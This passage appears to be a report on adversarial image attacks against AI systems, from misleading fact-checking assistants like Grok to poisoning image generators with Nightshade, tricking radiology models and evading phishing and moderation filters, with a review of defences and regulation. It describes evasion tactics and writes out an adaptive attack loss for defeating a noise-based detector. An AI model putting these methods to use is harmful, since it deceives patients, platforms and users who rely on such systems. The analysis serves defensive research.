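The best data on how people use assistants to check claims come from X, because Grok's replies there are public. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and another assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These requests, roughly 7,000 a day, made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two assistants. Indicator, a publication that reported on the study, described "@grok is this true?" as the most common message to Grok in the six months after its integration into X.

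*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a higher share in a random sample of 169,137 requests to Grok from March to May 2025. It classified 17.8% as attempts to verify something and another 36.6% as requests for information, such as "Who is in this picture?". The sample covered all languages, and most requests were not in English, which may explain part of the difference.

The main figures in both studies combine questions about images with questions about text, but people do ask about photographs. In June 2025, for example, California governor Gavin Newsom posted two photos of National Guard troops sleeping on a crowded floor. X users immediately asked Grok whether the photos were real, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*.

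Bobek and colleagues also found that 79.8% of requests were replies within existing conversations. Somebody who posts an altered picture can therefore expect others to ask Grok about it, but usually cannot control how they word the question. Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked, so a single false answer would mislead few people unless somebody shared it, for example as a screenshot.

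### Mistakes without any perturbation

Assistants also make many mistakes about images that nobody has perturbed. In June 2025, X users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly answered that the video appeared to be real, partly because Grok relied on genuine news reports about the war, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

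The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models in February 2026, using claims that its reporters were about to check. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated an AI-generated picture of a damaged aeroplane window as real. Another Gemini model labelled genuine footage of a market fire as AI-generated. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

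Google and OpenAI disputed how well the trial reflected normal use. Google said that some of the models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a later test. OpenAI objected that the questions had gone through a developer interface and that some contained links to posts instead of the image files. X did not reply.

Someone who wants an assistant to accept an AI-generated picture as real may therefore not need a perturbation, at least during breaking news. Some of the assistants in Full Fact's trial corrected themselves after it published its articles, so such mistakes may not last. A perturbation is more useful to someone who wants a specific wrong answer, such as the name of an innocent person, and wants to test the image before posting it. It could also keep working after reliable reports appear, as it did with the article that named Ahn.

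Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, the company that develops Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They write in their paper that they had received no response. ICML, a major machine learning conference, lists the study in its 2026 programme. One of the paper's headings refers to validating the attacks "in the wild", by which the researchers mean that they tested commercial products themselves. When they discuss what platforms should do, they write of attacks that might "start appearing in the wild". Their study is therefore evidence that such attacks are feasible, not that anyone has used them.

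## What is recorded of use outside research

Researchers can show that a perturbation misleads ChatGPT even if nobody has used one against ChatGPT's users. Security catalogues and news reports often list such tests alongside real attacks. Sorting the evidence into three grades (demonstration, use and effect) separates the tests from the attacks.

| Grade | What the evidence must show | Proof in medicine | Proof online |
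|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An attack works on a system in public use | A marketed diagnostic product misreads a perturbed scan in a test | A platform's filter or assistant misreads a perturbed picture in a test |
| Use | Someone other than a researcher has used the attack | A perturbed file in a real insurance claim, archive or drug trial | A perturbed picture that somebody posted to mislead a system |
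| Effect | The attack changed a diagnosis or what people saw | A diagnosis that changes when the software reads the clean file | A post that stayed up, or an answer that users received, because of the perturbation |

The evidence for each kind of altered image needs to be graded separately. The explicit adverts on Tieba and Weibo are good evidence that visible obfuscation has been used, and probably that it worked, but they are not evidence for other kinds of alteration.

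In medicine, perturbations have barely been demonstrated outside research models. The classifier studies attacked only such models. Perturbed scans partly changed the findings that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported, but neither is a diagnostic device. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no real attack, and the reports of later hospital breaches mention no altered scans.

In many demonstrations, perturbations have misled commercial assistants, image search engines and the AI-image detector HIVE. There is much less evidence that they have been used online outside research, and a 2018 search of Tieba and Weibo found none.

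### What phishers did to get past a detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack AI systems mostly use simple tricks, while researchers study elaborate ones. The team included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, who could describe systems that outsiders rarely see.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) includes a case study of software that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The software uses a visual model to recognise pages that copy a known brand. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 phishing pages that evaded detection. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of case files from the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, lists 11 tactics that the phishers used. The most common were restyling the company's name (25 cases), blurring its logo (23) and cropping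 (20). The counts for all 11 tactics add up to 147, so some pages apparently combined several. Other parts of the detection system still worked.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the phishing pages used a known adversarial attack. This is more informative than the Tieba and Weibo result, because a phisher, unlike those advertisers, would benefit from an invisible change. Phishers blurred logos instead, presumably because it was easy and worked well enough.

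The 100 pages are a small sample from one company. Even if they were chosen at random, finding no perturbations among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. A faint pattern on a logo would also be easy to miss in a screenshot.

Another case study, from Facebook, helps explain why attackers might not bother with adversarial perturbations. The platform combines several automated systems instead of relying on a single classifier that returns "blocked" or "allowed". A spammer who posts a pornographic picture to lure people to a link may not learn whether the platform acted, when, or why, and trial and error works poorly without that feedback.

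Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that computing an adversarial example was less expensive than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark. He also asked why his company should prioritise defending against these attacks when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

In a review of research, the team found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences to them, at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% used standard benchmark data in their experiments. The size of the literature on perturbed images therefore reflects what researchers find convenient to study as well as what might be dangerous.

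Later papers still rely on this work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects intruders on computer networks, cites it for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. This statement repeats the 2022 finding rather than reporting a new search, and it concerns network traffic, not images.

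### An audit of supposedly real attacks

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) checked eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks on AI. The researchers took most of the cases from MITRE ATLAS and added some from well-known papers. They left out cases with no second source and cases that relied only on human effort, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts.

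| Case | Who was responsible | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | Security researchers | Adding text that the software trusted to malicious files |
| Translation service | Academics | Sending many queries and training a copy on the answers |
| Clearview AI | Security researchers | Finding a face recognition company's files on a badly configured server |
| Face recognition | Academics | Wearing a visible printed pattern on a hat |
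| Proofpoint spam filter | Security researchers | Training a copy on scores that the filter left in emails |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals | Passing face checks with stolen photographs and deepfakes |
| Google search results | Microsoft, according to Google | Copying results, which Microsoft denied doing as described |
| Voice recognition | Academics | Playing a computed sound while someone spoke |

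Researchers therefore carried out six of the eight, and neither of the other two involved a computed perturbation. The only clear crime was the tax fraud, in which the criminals invoiced the government under false identities and obtained $77 million.

According to Eykholt and colleagues, the fraudsters took high-definition photographs of real people, used a deepfake app to make the faces move, and fed the result into the face recognition app through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. The researchers call this a real case of adversarial evasion, though closer to brute force than to the attacks in research papers. By this report's definitions, the images were synthetic. The case is evidence that criminals will fool an image-reading system for money, but not that they compute perturbations to do it.

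Researchers can also overstate their findings by calling them practical. Raff and colleagues noted that someone who wears the printed hat to avoid recognition might attract more attention from people. They classed the spam filter attack as limited because it dealt with only one part of the email company's defences.

The audit doesn't show that real attacks are absent, because its eight famous cases are not a representative sample. It also predates the general assistants that now read images for millions of people. Raff and colleagues did not count attacks on hospitals, but suggested that ransomware pays criminals better for less effort. They said hospitals might use AI to detect fraud in payroll and billing, so an attacker could have something to gain there. In a peer-reviewed version published in 2025, they still argued that most applications may have no immediate need for models built to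 resist these attacks.

### How many systems outsiders could attack

An attacker needs some access to a system. To estimate how often outsiders have it, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, 15.5% of them at healthcare companies (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. In 34.6% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model.

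Grosse and colleagues also asked participants how many inputs an outsider could submit to their systems. About 37% allowed none, roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. For comparison, eight of 11 research papers on black-box attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of participants named that range, but systems with no limit also permit that many queries. In total, about 29% of participants allowed at least 100 queries, including those who set no limit.

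These figures measure the opportunity for attacks rather than attacks themselves, and they don't separate image systems from other systems or hospitals from other employers. An attacker who relies on transfer may need to submit only one finished image, so a query limit would not stop them.

There is some evidence that working AI systems are attacked in practice. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported a small number of AI security incidents, including evasion, which means altering an input so that a model misjudges it. Evasion also covers reworded spam and disguised malware, so these incidents might not involve images or computed changes.

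The survey also asked participants how likely they thought they were to notice an attack. Their answers, on a scale from 1 to 100, centred on 50 and spread evenly on both sides. Grosse and colleagues decided that the question had not produced usable information. Many practitioners may not have known the answer.

### What incident catalogues can record

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, contains both attacks discovered in the wild and exercises in which experts tested a system. In one such exercise, staff at the security company Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector. Readers therefore have to check whether an ATLAS entry is evidence of a demonstration or of actual use.

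Japan's AI Safety Institute published another such catalogue, the second edition of *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, in April 2026. It sorts attacks into 12 types and lists attacks on image classifiers and vision-language models under evasion. The institute drew these from academic papers and other sources to help organisations plan their defences. The entries cite the literature and list what an attacker would need, such as access to a model's internals or a large number of queries, but they do not show that anyone outside research has carried out the attack.

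The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, largely from the news, so it can include an attack only after somebody has noticed it and written about it. A journalist who reports that an assistant gave dangerous advice about a mushroom might not know that the photograph of it contained an invisible pattern.

Medical-device reports have a similar weakness. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could lead to them. A hospital that discovers a missed tumour can report that the software classified the scan as normal. Unless someone suspects tampering and still has a clean copy of the scan, this will look like a report of an ordinary error. Searching these reports for the word "adversarial" would find only cases where an investigator had already identified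 the cause.

### Adversa's claim of a mass campaign

The boldest claim of use comes from Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services. Its article *Content moderation systems of two biggest and most popular internet platforms* describes a "massive campaign affecting millions of users". The article is undated but treats the EU's Digital Services Act, which entered into force in November 2022, as recent news.

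Adversa's researchers found pornographic pictures with lines of noise on a large platform that they do not name. People who clicked on a picture reached a website with versions for more than 20 regions, and some pages asked them to install malicious software. A few weeks later, the researchers saw similar pictures on a large social network. These pictures advertised profiles with nude content.

The researchers submitted the pictures to several public moderation services to find out whether the lines were meant to beat a filter. The services rated the pictures with lines 100% safe, although harmless pictures scored only about 90%. A classifier that Adversa had trained also failed to block them. The company inferred from the unusually high scores and the success against several models that somebody had designed the lines as an adversarial attack.

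The scores fit that explanation. An attacker who optimises an image against a classifier often pushes its score well past the threshold, and the perturbed medical images of 2018 also produced more confident answers than the originals. But a classifier might give a very high safety score to any picture covered in lines, for example because it no longer detects a person. Success against several models doesn't show which explanation is right, because plain noise, blur and stickers also get past several filters at once.

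Adversa AI gives no scores for the same pictures without lines, so it isn't certain that the lines caused the failure. A simple experiment could have tested both points:

1. Remove the lines, or find the original pictures, and check that the services flag them.
2. Draw lines of the same width, colour and number in random positions on the originals.
3. Compare the scores. If random lines work as well, nobody needed to compute them. If only the original arrangement works, computation becomes much more likely.

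People could see the lines, so they are visible obfuscation rather than an adversarial perturbation, even if a computer chose their positions. The claim about scale is hard to assess because Adversa does not say how many pictures it found or how it arrived at "millions". The article is reasonable evidence that somebody got altered pornography past filters on two platforms, but it doesn't establish that they used gradients.

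### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists who want to protect their work are the clearest case of people outside research deliberately putting computed perturbations online. A team at the University of Chicago released two free programs for this, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024.

Glaze is meant to stop someone from training an image generator to copy an artist's style. The program makes a version of the artwork in a very different style, such as that of a famous painter. It then slightly changes the original so that an image encoder represents it more like the restyled version. A generator trained on many such pictures should learn the wrong style and produce poor imitations.

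Nightshade is designed to damage what a model learns about a subject. For example, it might alter the pixels of a correctly captioned picture of a dog until the encoder represents the picture as a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pairs starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator.

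The team reported 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days, and downloads of Glaze ran into the millions. These figures don't measure how many artists used the programs or how many altered pictures are online. Some people will have downloaded a program several times or never used it.

The evidence for an effect on trained models is strongest in the laboratory, and it is disputed even there. In 2024 Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported that simple steps, such as enlarging a picture with AI software before training on it, defeated Glaze and similar tools. Nightshade's results come from experiments in which the researchers controlled how many poisoned pictures went into training. A company that collects pictures from the web may discard some of the poisoned ones, resize the rest and mix them with many clean pictures of the same subject.

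Download figures for Glaze and Nightshade are evidence that people use these tools, but not that the tools change what image generators produce. To establish that, someone would have to show that a generator people use draws a subject or style wrongly, and that it stops doing so when its developer trains it without the altered pictures. Even this would not show that anyone had misled a content filter or an assistant.

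### Why missing reports are weak evidence

A victim of a successful perturbation has little to report, because the picture looks normal and the wrong answer resembles ordinary AI errors. Only someone who has the original file can compare it with the altered one, and an insurer or platform usually receives only the altered file.

For attacks to be recorded, organisations also have to be looking for them. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about attacks on AI models. In another survey in 2021, many developers said they had never thought about securing their models. A company that does discover an attack may keep quiet to protect its reputation or to avoid teaching others the method.

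Automatic detectors would help less than their accuracy suggests. Suppose a platform receives 10 million images, 100 of which have perturbations. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 95 of the perturbed images and about 100,000 unperturbed ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be real. At a minute per image, a person would need about 1,670 hours to check them all, and would often see nothing wrong with the perturbed images either.

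| False alarm rate | Real cases flagged | Innocent images flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The platform could not infer the attack from the number of alerts either. The detector in the first row would raise about 100,000 alerts with no perturbed images and 100,094 with 100 of them. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 300 from one batch of 10 million to the next.

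Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's answers against careful human labels, which puts an upper limit on how common attacks can be. This works well for common attacks but not for rare ones. In the example above, one image in 100,000 is perturbed, so a platform would have to check about 300,000 random images for a 95% chance of including even one perturbed image. The checkers would then see that the model had made a mistake but would still need to find out why.

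### What silence can still tell us

The absence of reports is stronger evidence against widespread use than against isolated cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that each campaign has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 60% if there had been 10 campaigns, but only 0.6% if there had been 100. If each campaign had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of 100 would be 37%, so a lack of reports would be unsurprising. The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of exposure, which nobody has measured.

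Other attacks on AI systems do become public. Twitter users manipulated Tay openly, investigators uncovered the Chinese tax fraud, and security companies routinely publish the tricks that get malware and phishing pages past their products. Most of these are easier to notice than a perturbation, since anyone can see a racist post or a blurred logo. The tax fraud is more comparable because the criminals wanted their images to pass as genuine, and it still became public once the amount of money involved was large enough.

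Whether a company can detect an attack depends partly on the attacker's method. In a test by Eykholt and colleagues, a query-based attack on a small image classifier needed about 63 queries on average, many of them nearly identical pictures sent in quick succession. A company that kept and examined its logs could spot that pattern. An attacker who computes the change on a surrogate model and submits only the finished picture leaves no such pattern, so a lack of suspicious queries does little to rule out this kind of transfer attack.

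The lack of reported attacks is probably stronger evidence that they are not happening in online information than that they are not happening in medicine. Anyone can download an altered picture posted on X and read Grok's replies to it, and journalists and fact-checkers already look for Grok's mistakes. A campaign that repeatedly made Grok give the same false answer about ordinary-looking pictures would have a fair chance of being noticed, although someone would still have to test the files to identify the cause. Images from insurance claims and drug trials stay in private archives, where outsiders cannot examine them and the people who hold them may have no reason to check.

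## Defences and the rules that require them

An organisation can protect an AI system without knowing whether anyone has attacked it. It can make the model harder to fool, or make altered images harder to deliver and wrong answers easier to notice. Researchers have worked mostly on the first approach, and many of the defences they proposed soon failed.

### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on the training images after an attacker has done their worst to each one. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

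min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and y for the correct label. The training program runs projected gradient descent against the current weights to find a damaging δ for each image, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

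The linear classifier shows why this lowers accuracy. An attacker with a budget of 2/255 could move its score by 1.18, so a diseased image has to score above 1.18, not just above zero, to be safe. Training can reduce this shift by shrinking the weights on pixels that each carry a little information, but that information helped classify ordinary images. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered a large network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. An iterated attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the trained network's accuracy to 45.8%, but without the training its accuracy would have been close to zero.

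The medical evidence on defences is thinner. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) reported that adversarial training of a skin lesion classifier cut the success rate of attacks by 58% and accuracy on clean images by 12%. When they added JPEG compression and filters, the system blocked 72% of altered images and lost only 3% of its accuracy. I am wary of these figures because the methods section describes only Nightshade, which corrupts training data, and gives no perturbation budget or number of steps for the attacks that the defences supposedly blocked.

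 They also found that adding filters, which remove detail, made the loss of accuracy smaller, which is surprising.

### Smoothing, and what it can guarantee

Adversarial training offers no proof, because somebody may find a better attack. Randomised smoothing does offer one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If a share p of noisy copies gets that answer, no perturbation smaller than the certified radius R can change the vote:

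R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 gives 2.33. With σ = 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The certified radius is small for an image this large. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it allows each to change by about 0.4 of a brightness level. A change of 2/255 to every value has a size of 3.04, more than five times the radius. The guarantee is more useful against changes to a small area, since it would cover a change of nearly 15 levels to each of 100 values.

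More computation helps only a little. The software has to estimate p from a sample, so even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, it can certify a radius of only about 3.8 × σ, or 0.95 in this example. Certifying against a change of 2/255 everywhere needs much stronger noise. With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the noise equals the whole brightness range. The model would have to give the same answer on 99.88% of the noisy copies, even though few signs of disease would remain visible in them.

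Most models also become inaccurate on noisy images unless someone adapts them. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) describes two ways to adapt a model without changing its original weights. The first uses a few labelled examples to learn extra inputs, called prompts, for both the image and the text side. The second needs no labelled examples and trains small add-on components on noisy versions of the image while the model is in use. The researchers report significantly higher certified accuracy than earlier methods across several medical models and types of image.

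Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right with a certified radius of at least a chosen size, so the figure means little without that size. Smoothing's vote needs a fixed list of answers, such as a set of possible diagnoses. Two written reports can differ in wording but agree on the diagnosis, so smoothing does not directly protect the free-text findings that MedFocusLeak altered.

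### Cleaning the image first

Compressing, blurring or shrinking an image before the model processes it takes less computation than retraining the model. These steps can weaken a perturbation, as added noise did in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, unless the attacker accounts for them when calculating the perturbation.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that attackers can usually defeat a cleaning step even when it has no usable gradient. Their attack sends the image through the real cleaning step but uses a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. If a defence adds randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. They examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient, and the researchers broke six of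 those completely and one partly.

### A detector for radiology models

Detection leaves the model unchanged and tries to flag altered images for a person to check. In October 2026, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a simple method for radiology models:

1. Record the model's score for the image.
2. Add weak random noise, with a standard deviation of about eight brightness levels, and record the new score. Do this eight times and take the median.
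3. Flag the image if the score has moved by more than twice the standard deviation of the shifts seen in clean images.

The idea is that noise barely affects the answer for a clean image but disrupts a perturbation, so the answer for an altered image moves back towards the correct one. The researchers tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with four standard attacks. On average, the detector flagged 94.8% of altered images and 3.0% of clean ones. The abstract's figure of 99.8% is the highest among the 36 combinations of network, image type and attack, and the lowest was 81.7%.

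These averages leave out images that the model had misread before the attack and attacks that failed to change the answer. For one network, the researchers also reported results on all 624 chest X-rays, including failed attacks, and the detector flagged 86.1%. Missing a failed attack does no harm, so this figure may understate the detector's usefulness. In the same test, the detector flagged 98.0% of images on which the model's original score was close to the correct label, but a hospital that receives an altered scan has neither the original score nor the correct label. A department that analysed 1,000 clean images a day would also get about 30 false alarms.

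In their conclusion, the researchers claim "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", but they did not try to make one. Elsewhere they write more carefully that the method's resistance to adaptive attacks depends on how difficult it is to create an attack that survives noise, but how difficult this is remains an open question.

Their evidence that noise destroys perturbations is weak. They compared images before and after adding noise and reported a mean squared error of 0.001 for a clean X-ray but 0.225 for a perturbation on its own. The same noise should produce an error of about 0.0009 in either case, so the gap probably comes from rescaling the perturbation before the comparison. In any case, adding noise leaves the perturbation in the image. In the linear example, noise of this strength would move the score by only about 0.012, whether or not anyone had attacked the image, which is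 too little for the detector to pick up.

The detector works better on deep networks, but the test attacks may have made detection easier. The iterated attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, which left each image just past the boundary between two answers, where weak noise can easily change the answer back. An attacker can instead continue until the model is confident in the wrong answer, as Finlayson and colleagues' white-box attacks did in 2018.

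### What would support the claim

Earlier detectors also looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods from seven papers published over the previous year and broke all ten by choosing a suitable loss function for each. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use.

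The corresponding loss for the 2026 detector is easy to write. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

average over η of [ L( f(x + δ + η), wrong answer ) + λ × | f(x + δ) − f(x + δ + η) | ]

where η is random noise like the detector's, f is the model's score and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. The first term makes the wrong answer survive noise, and the second keeps the score steady, which is what the detector checks. This is the averaging method that Athalye and colleagues used against other randomised defences.

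Nobody seems to have run this attack on the new detector, and it could fail. A perturbation that survives noise may have to be larger, and on X-rays Bortsova and colleagues could already see changes at a budget of 0.02. A convincing test would need the following:

- The researchers fix the noise level and threshold on one set of clean images and report results on another.
- The attacker knows the model, the noise and the threshold, and optimises the combined loss over many steps, noise draws and random starting points.
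- The main result is the share of correctly read images on which the attack both changes the answer and avoids detection, at several budgets.
- The attack succeeds nearly always when the budget is very large. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty and its failure at small budgets proves nothing.
- Radiologists who have not seen the originals judge whether the successful images look altered.

If the attack worked only with perturbations large enough for radiologists to notice, the detector would still be valuable, even though the claim of impossibility was wrong. Independent researchers should also attempt the attack, because the people who build a defence have little reason to look hard for its failures.

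Simpler security tests are becoming cheap. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave AI agents a written specification for auditing the security of clinical prediction models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. The audited models read tables of patient data rather than images, and the audit's gradient test used only the one-step method. An adaptive attack is also harder to specify in advance because it has to fit the particular defence.

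### Protections outside the model

Other protections work with any model. Each stops different attackers, and the difference matters most for a clinic or company that submits its own images.

| Protection | Intruder in a hospital's systems | Clinic or company submitting its own images | Person posting a picture online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature made at capture | Catches changes made after signing | Catches changes to the file, but not to what the camera sees | Catches them only if the viewer expects a signature |
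| Comparison with earlier scans | Catches swapped scans, but not perturbations | Same | Usually no earlier picture to compare |
| Human reading | Catches clear errors by the AI, but not convincing fake tumours | Weak on borderline cases, and absent if payment is automatic | Depends on what the user knows |
| Limits on an assistant's verdicts | Little effect | Little effect | Exposes substitutions that the user can recognise |

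To sign a scan, the scanner computes a short code from the pixel values and uses a secret key to turn that code into a signature. Software that receives the scan repeats the calculation, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. If the AI tool had checked signatures before reading the scan, they would have exposed any change made on the cable that Mirsky and colleagues tapped, but not changes made by malware on the workstation before signing. Hospitals also have good reasons to crop, convert and anonymise scans. Each of these steps invalidates the original signature, so the software that performs it has to add its own.

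A submitter who controls how an image is taken can get a valid signature on a misleading one. A dermatologist could put a sticker on the lens or photograph a screen that shows a perturbed picture. Both are harder than editing a file because the perturbation has to survive being photographed. An insurer or drug regulator could have an independent clinic photograph or scan a random sample of patients again. This would also catch swapped images and painted lesions, but it costs more and can't be done once a mole has been removed.

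Provenance records use digital signatures to document the history of ordinary photographs. The camera signs the picture, and each editing program adds a signed entry describing what it changed. Platforms can lose these records when they process uploads, and most genuine photographs have never had one, so a missing record is weak evidence of tampering. A seller's product photographs often have legitimate edits, and a perturbation might look like another adjustment.

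Having a radiologist read the scan protects best when they form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, because in clear cases the two should then disagree if a perturbation has made the AI's answer wrong. A patient who asks an AI assistant about a scan at home does not have this protection.

Makers of assistants could have them always name the product they have identified and quote the text they can read on the packet. Many users would then spot a mismatch like the one between Roaccutane and Natalben. Assistants could also refuse to shorten an answer about medicines or wild food to a single verdict, even when the user wants only "the bottom line". These changes would help less with the death cap, because users who need to ask about it cannot tell it from an oyster mushroom themselves.

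### What the rules require

In the United States, the most recent final guidance is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026. It recommends threat modelling, security testing and controls on data integrity. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means "suggested or recommended, but not required". The guidance helps manufacturers to meet section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is binding. That section requires makers of "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet, to plan for vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and list their software components. The section does not mention adversarial perturbations.

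The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices comes closer, but it is still a draft, and the final version will not be binding either. The agency published it in January 2025 and marked it "Draft – Not for Implementation". Its cybersecurity section lists "model evasion" among the risks that makers of cyber devices should address, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing the document is one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

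In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices. The firm's examples are data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, so it is unclear how often the questions concern perturbed images.

The FDA has only begun to consult on how to regulate devices built on generative AI. It issued a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and is accepting comments until 19 October. The paper is "not draft guidance or policy" (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

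The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, is professional guidance for radiologists that took effect on 1 October 2026. It describes itself as "an educational tool" and warns against using it to establish a legal standard of care. It recommends encryption, restricted access, auditable logs, testing on local images before use and continued monitoring afterwards. It also advises against permanently storing an AI tool's output unless a physician has incorporated it into the report. These steps would hinder an intruder, but the document does not cover adversarial images or image signatures, and a model that passes a test on ordinary local images can still fail on perturbed ones.

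Practices have some incentive to follow the practice parameter, because doing so can earn them a designation from the college, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. The two societies had already published a white paper on cybersecurity, Chen, Desjardins and colleagues' *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). One of its authors, Reza Forghani, told Healthcare in Europe that hospitals should never load discs or USB drives of scans without rigorously checking them first. He was concerned about malware and stolen data, but the same check could also verify a signature.

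The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these rules that names adversarial examples in binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Their makers must include measures, "where appropriate", against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or what score it must reach in testing, so its practical effect will depend on technical standards and on what the bodies that assess products accept as appropriate.

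These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Under the Act as first adopted, AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body belong to the second group. The Act's own list includes AI that prices health insurance, but does not name software that checks claims or filters images on a platform. An insurer's melanoma classifier, the target in Finlayson and colleagues' example, could therefore fall outside Article 15.
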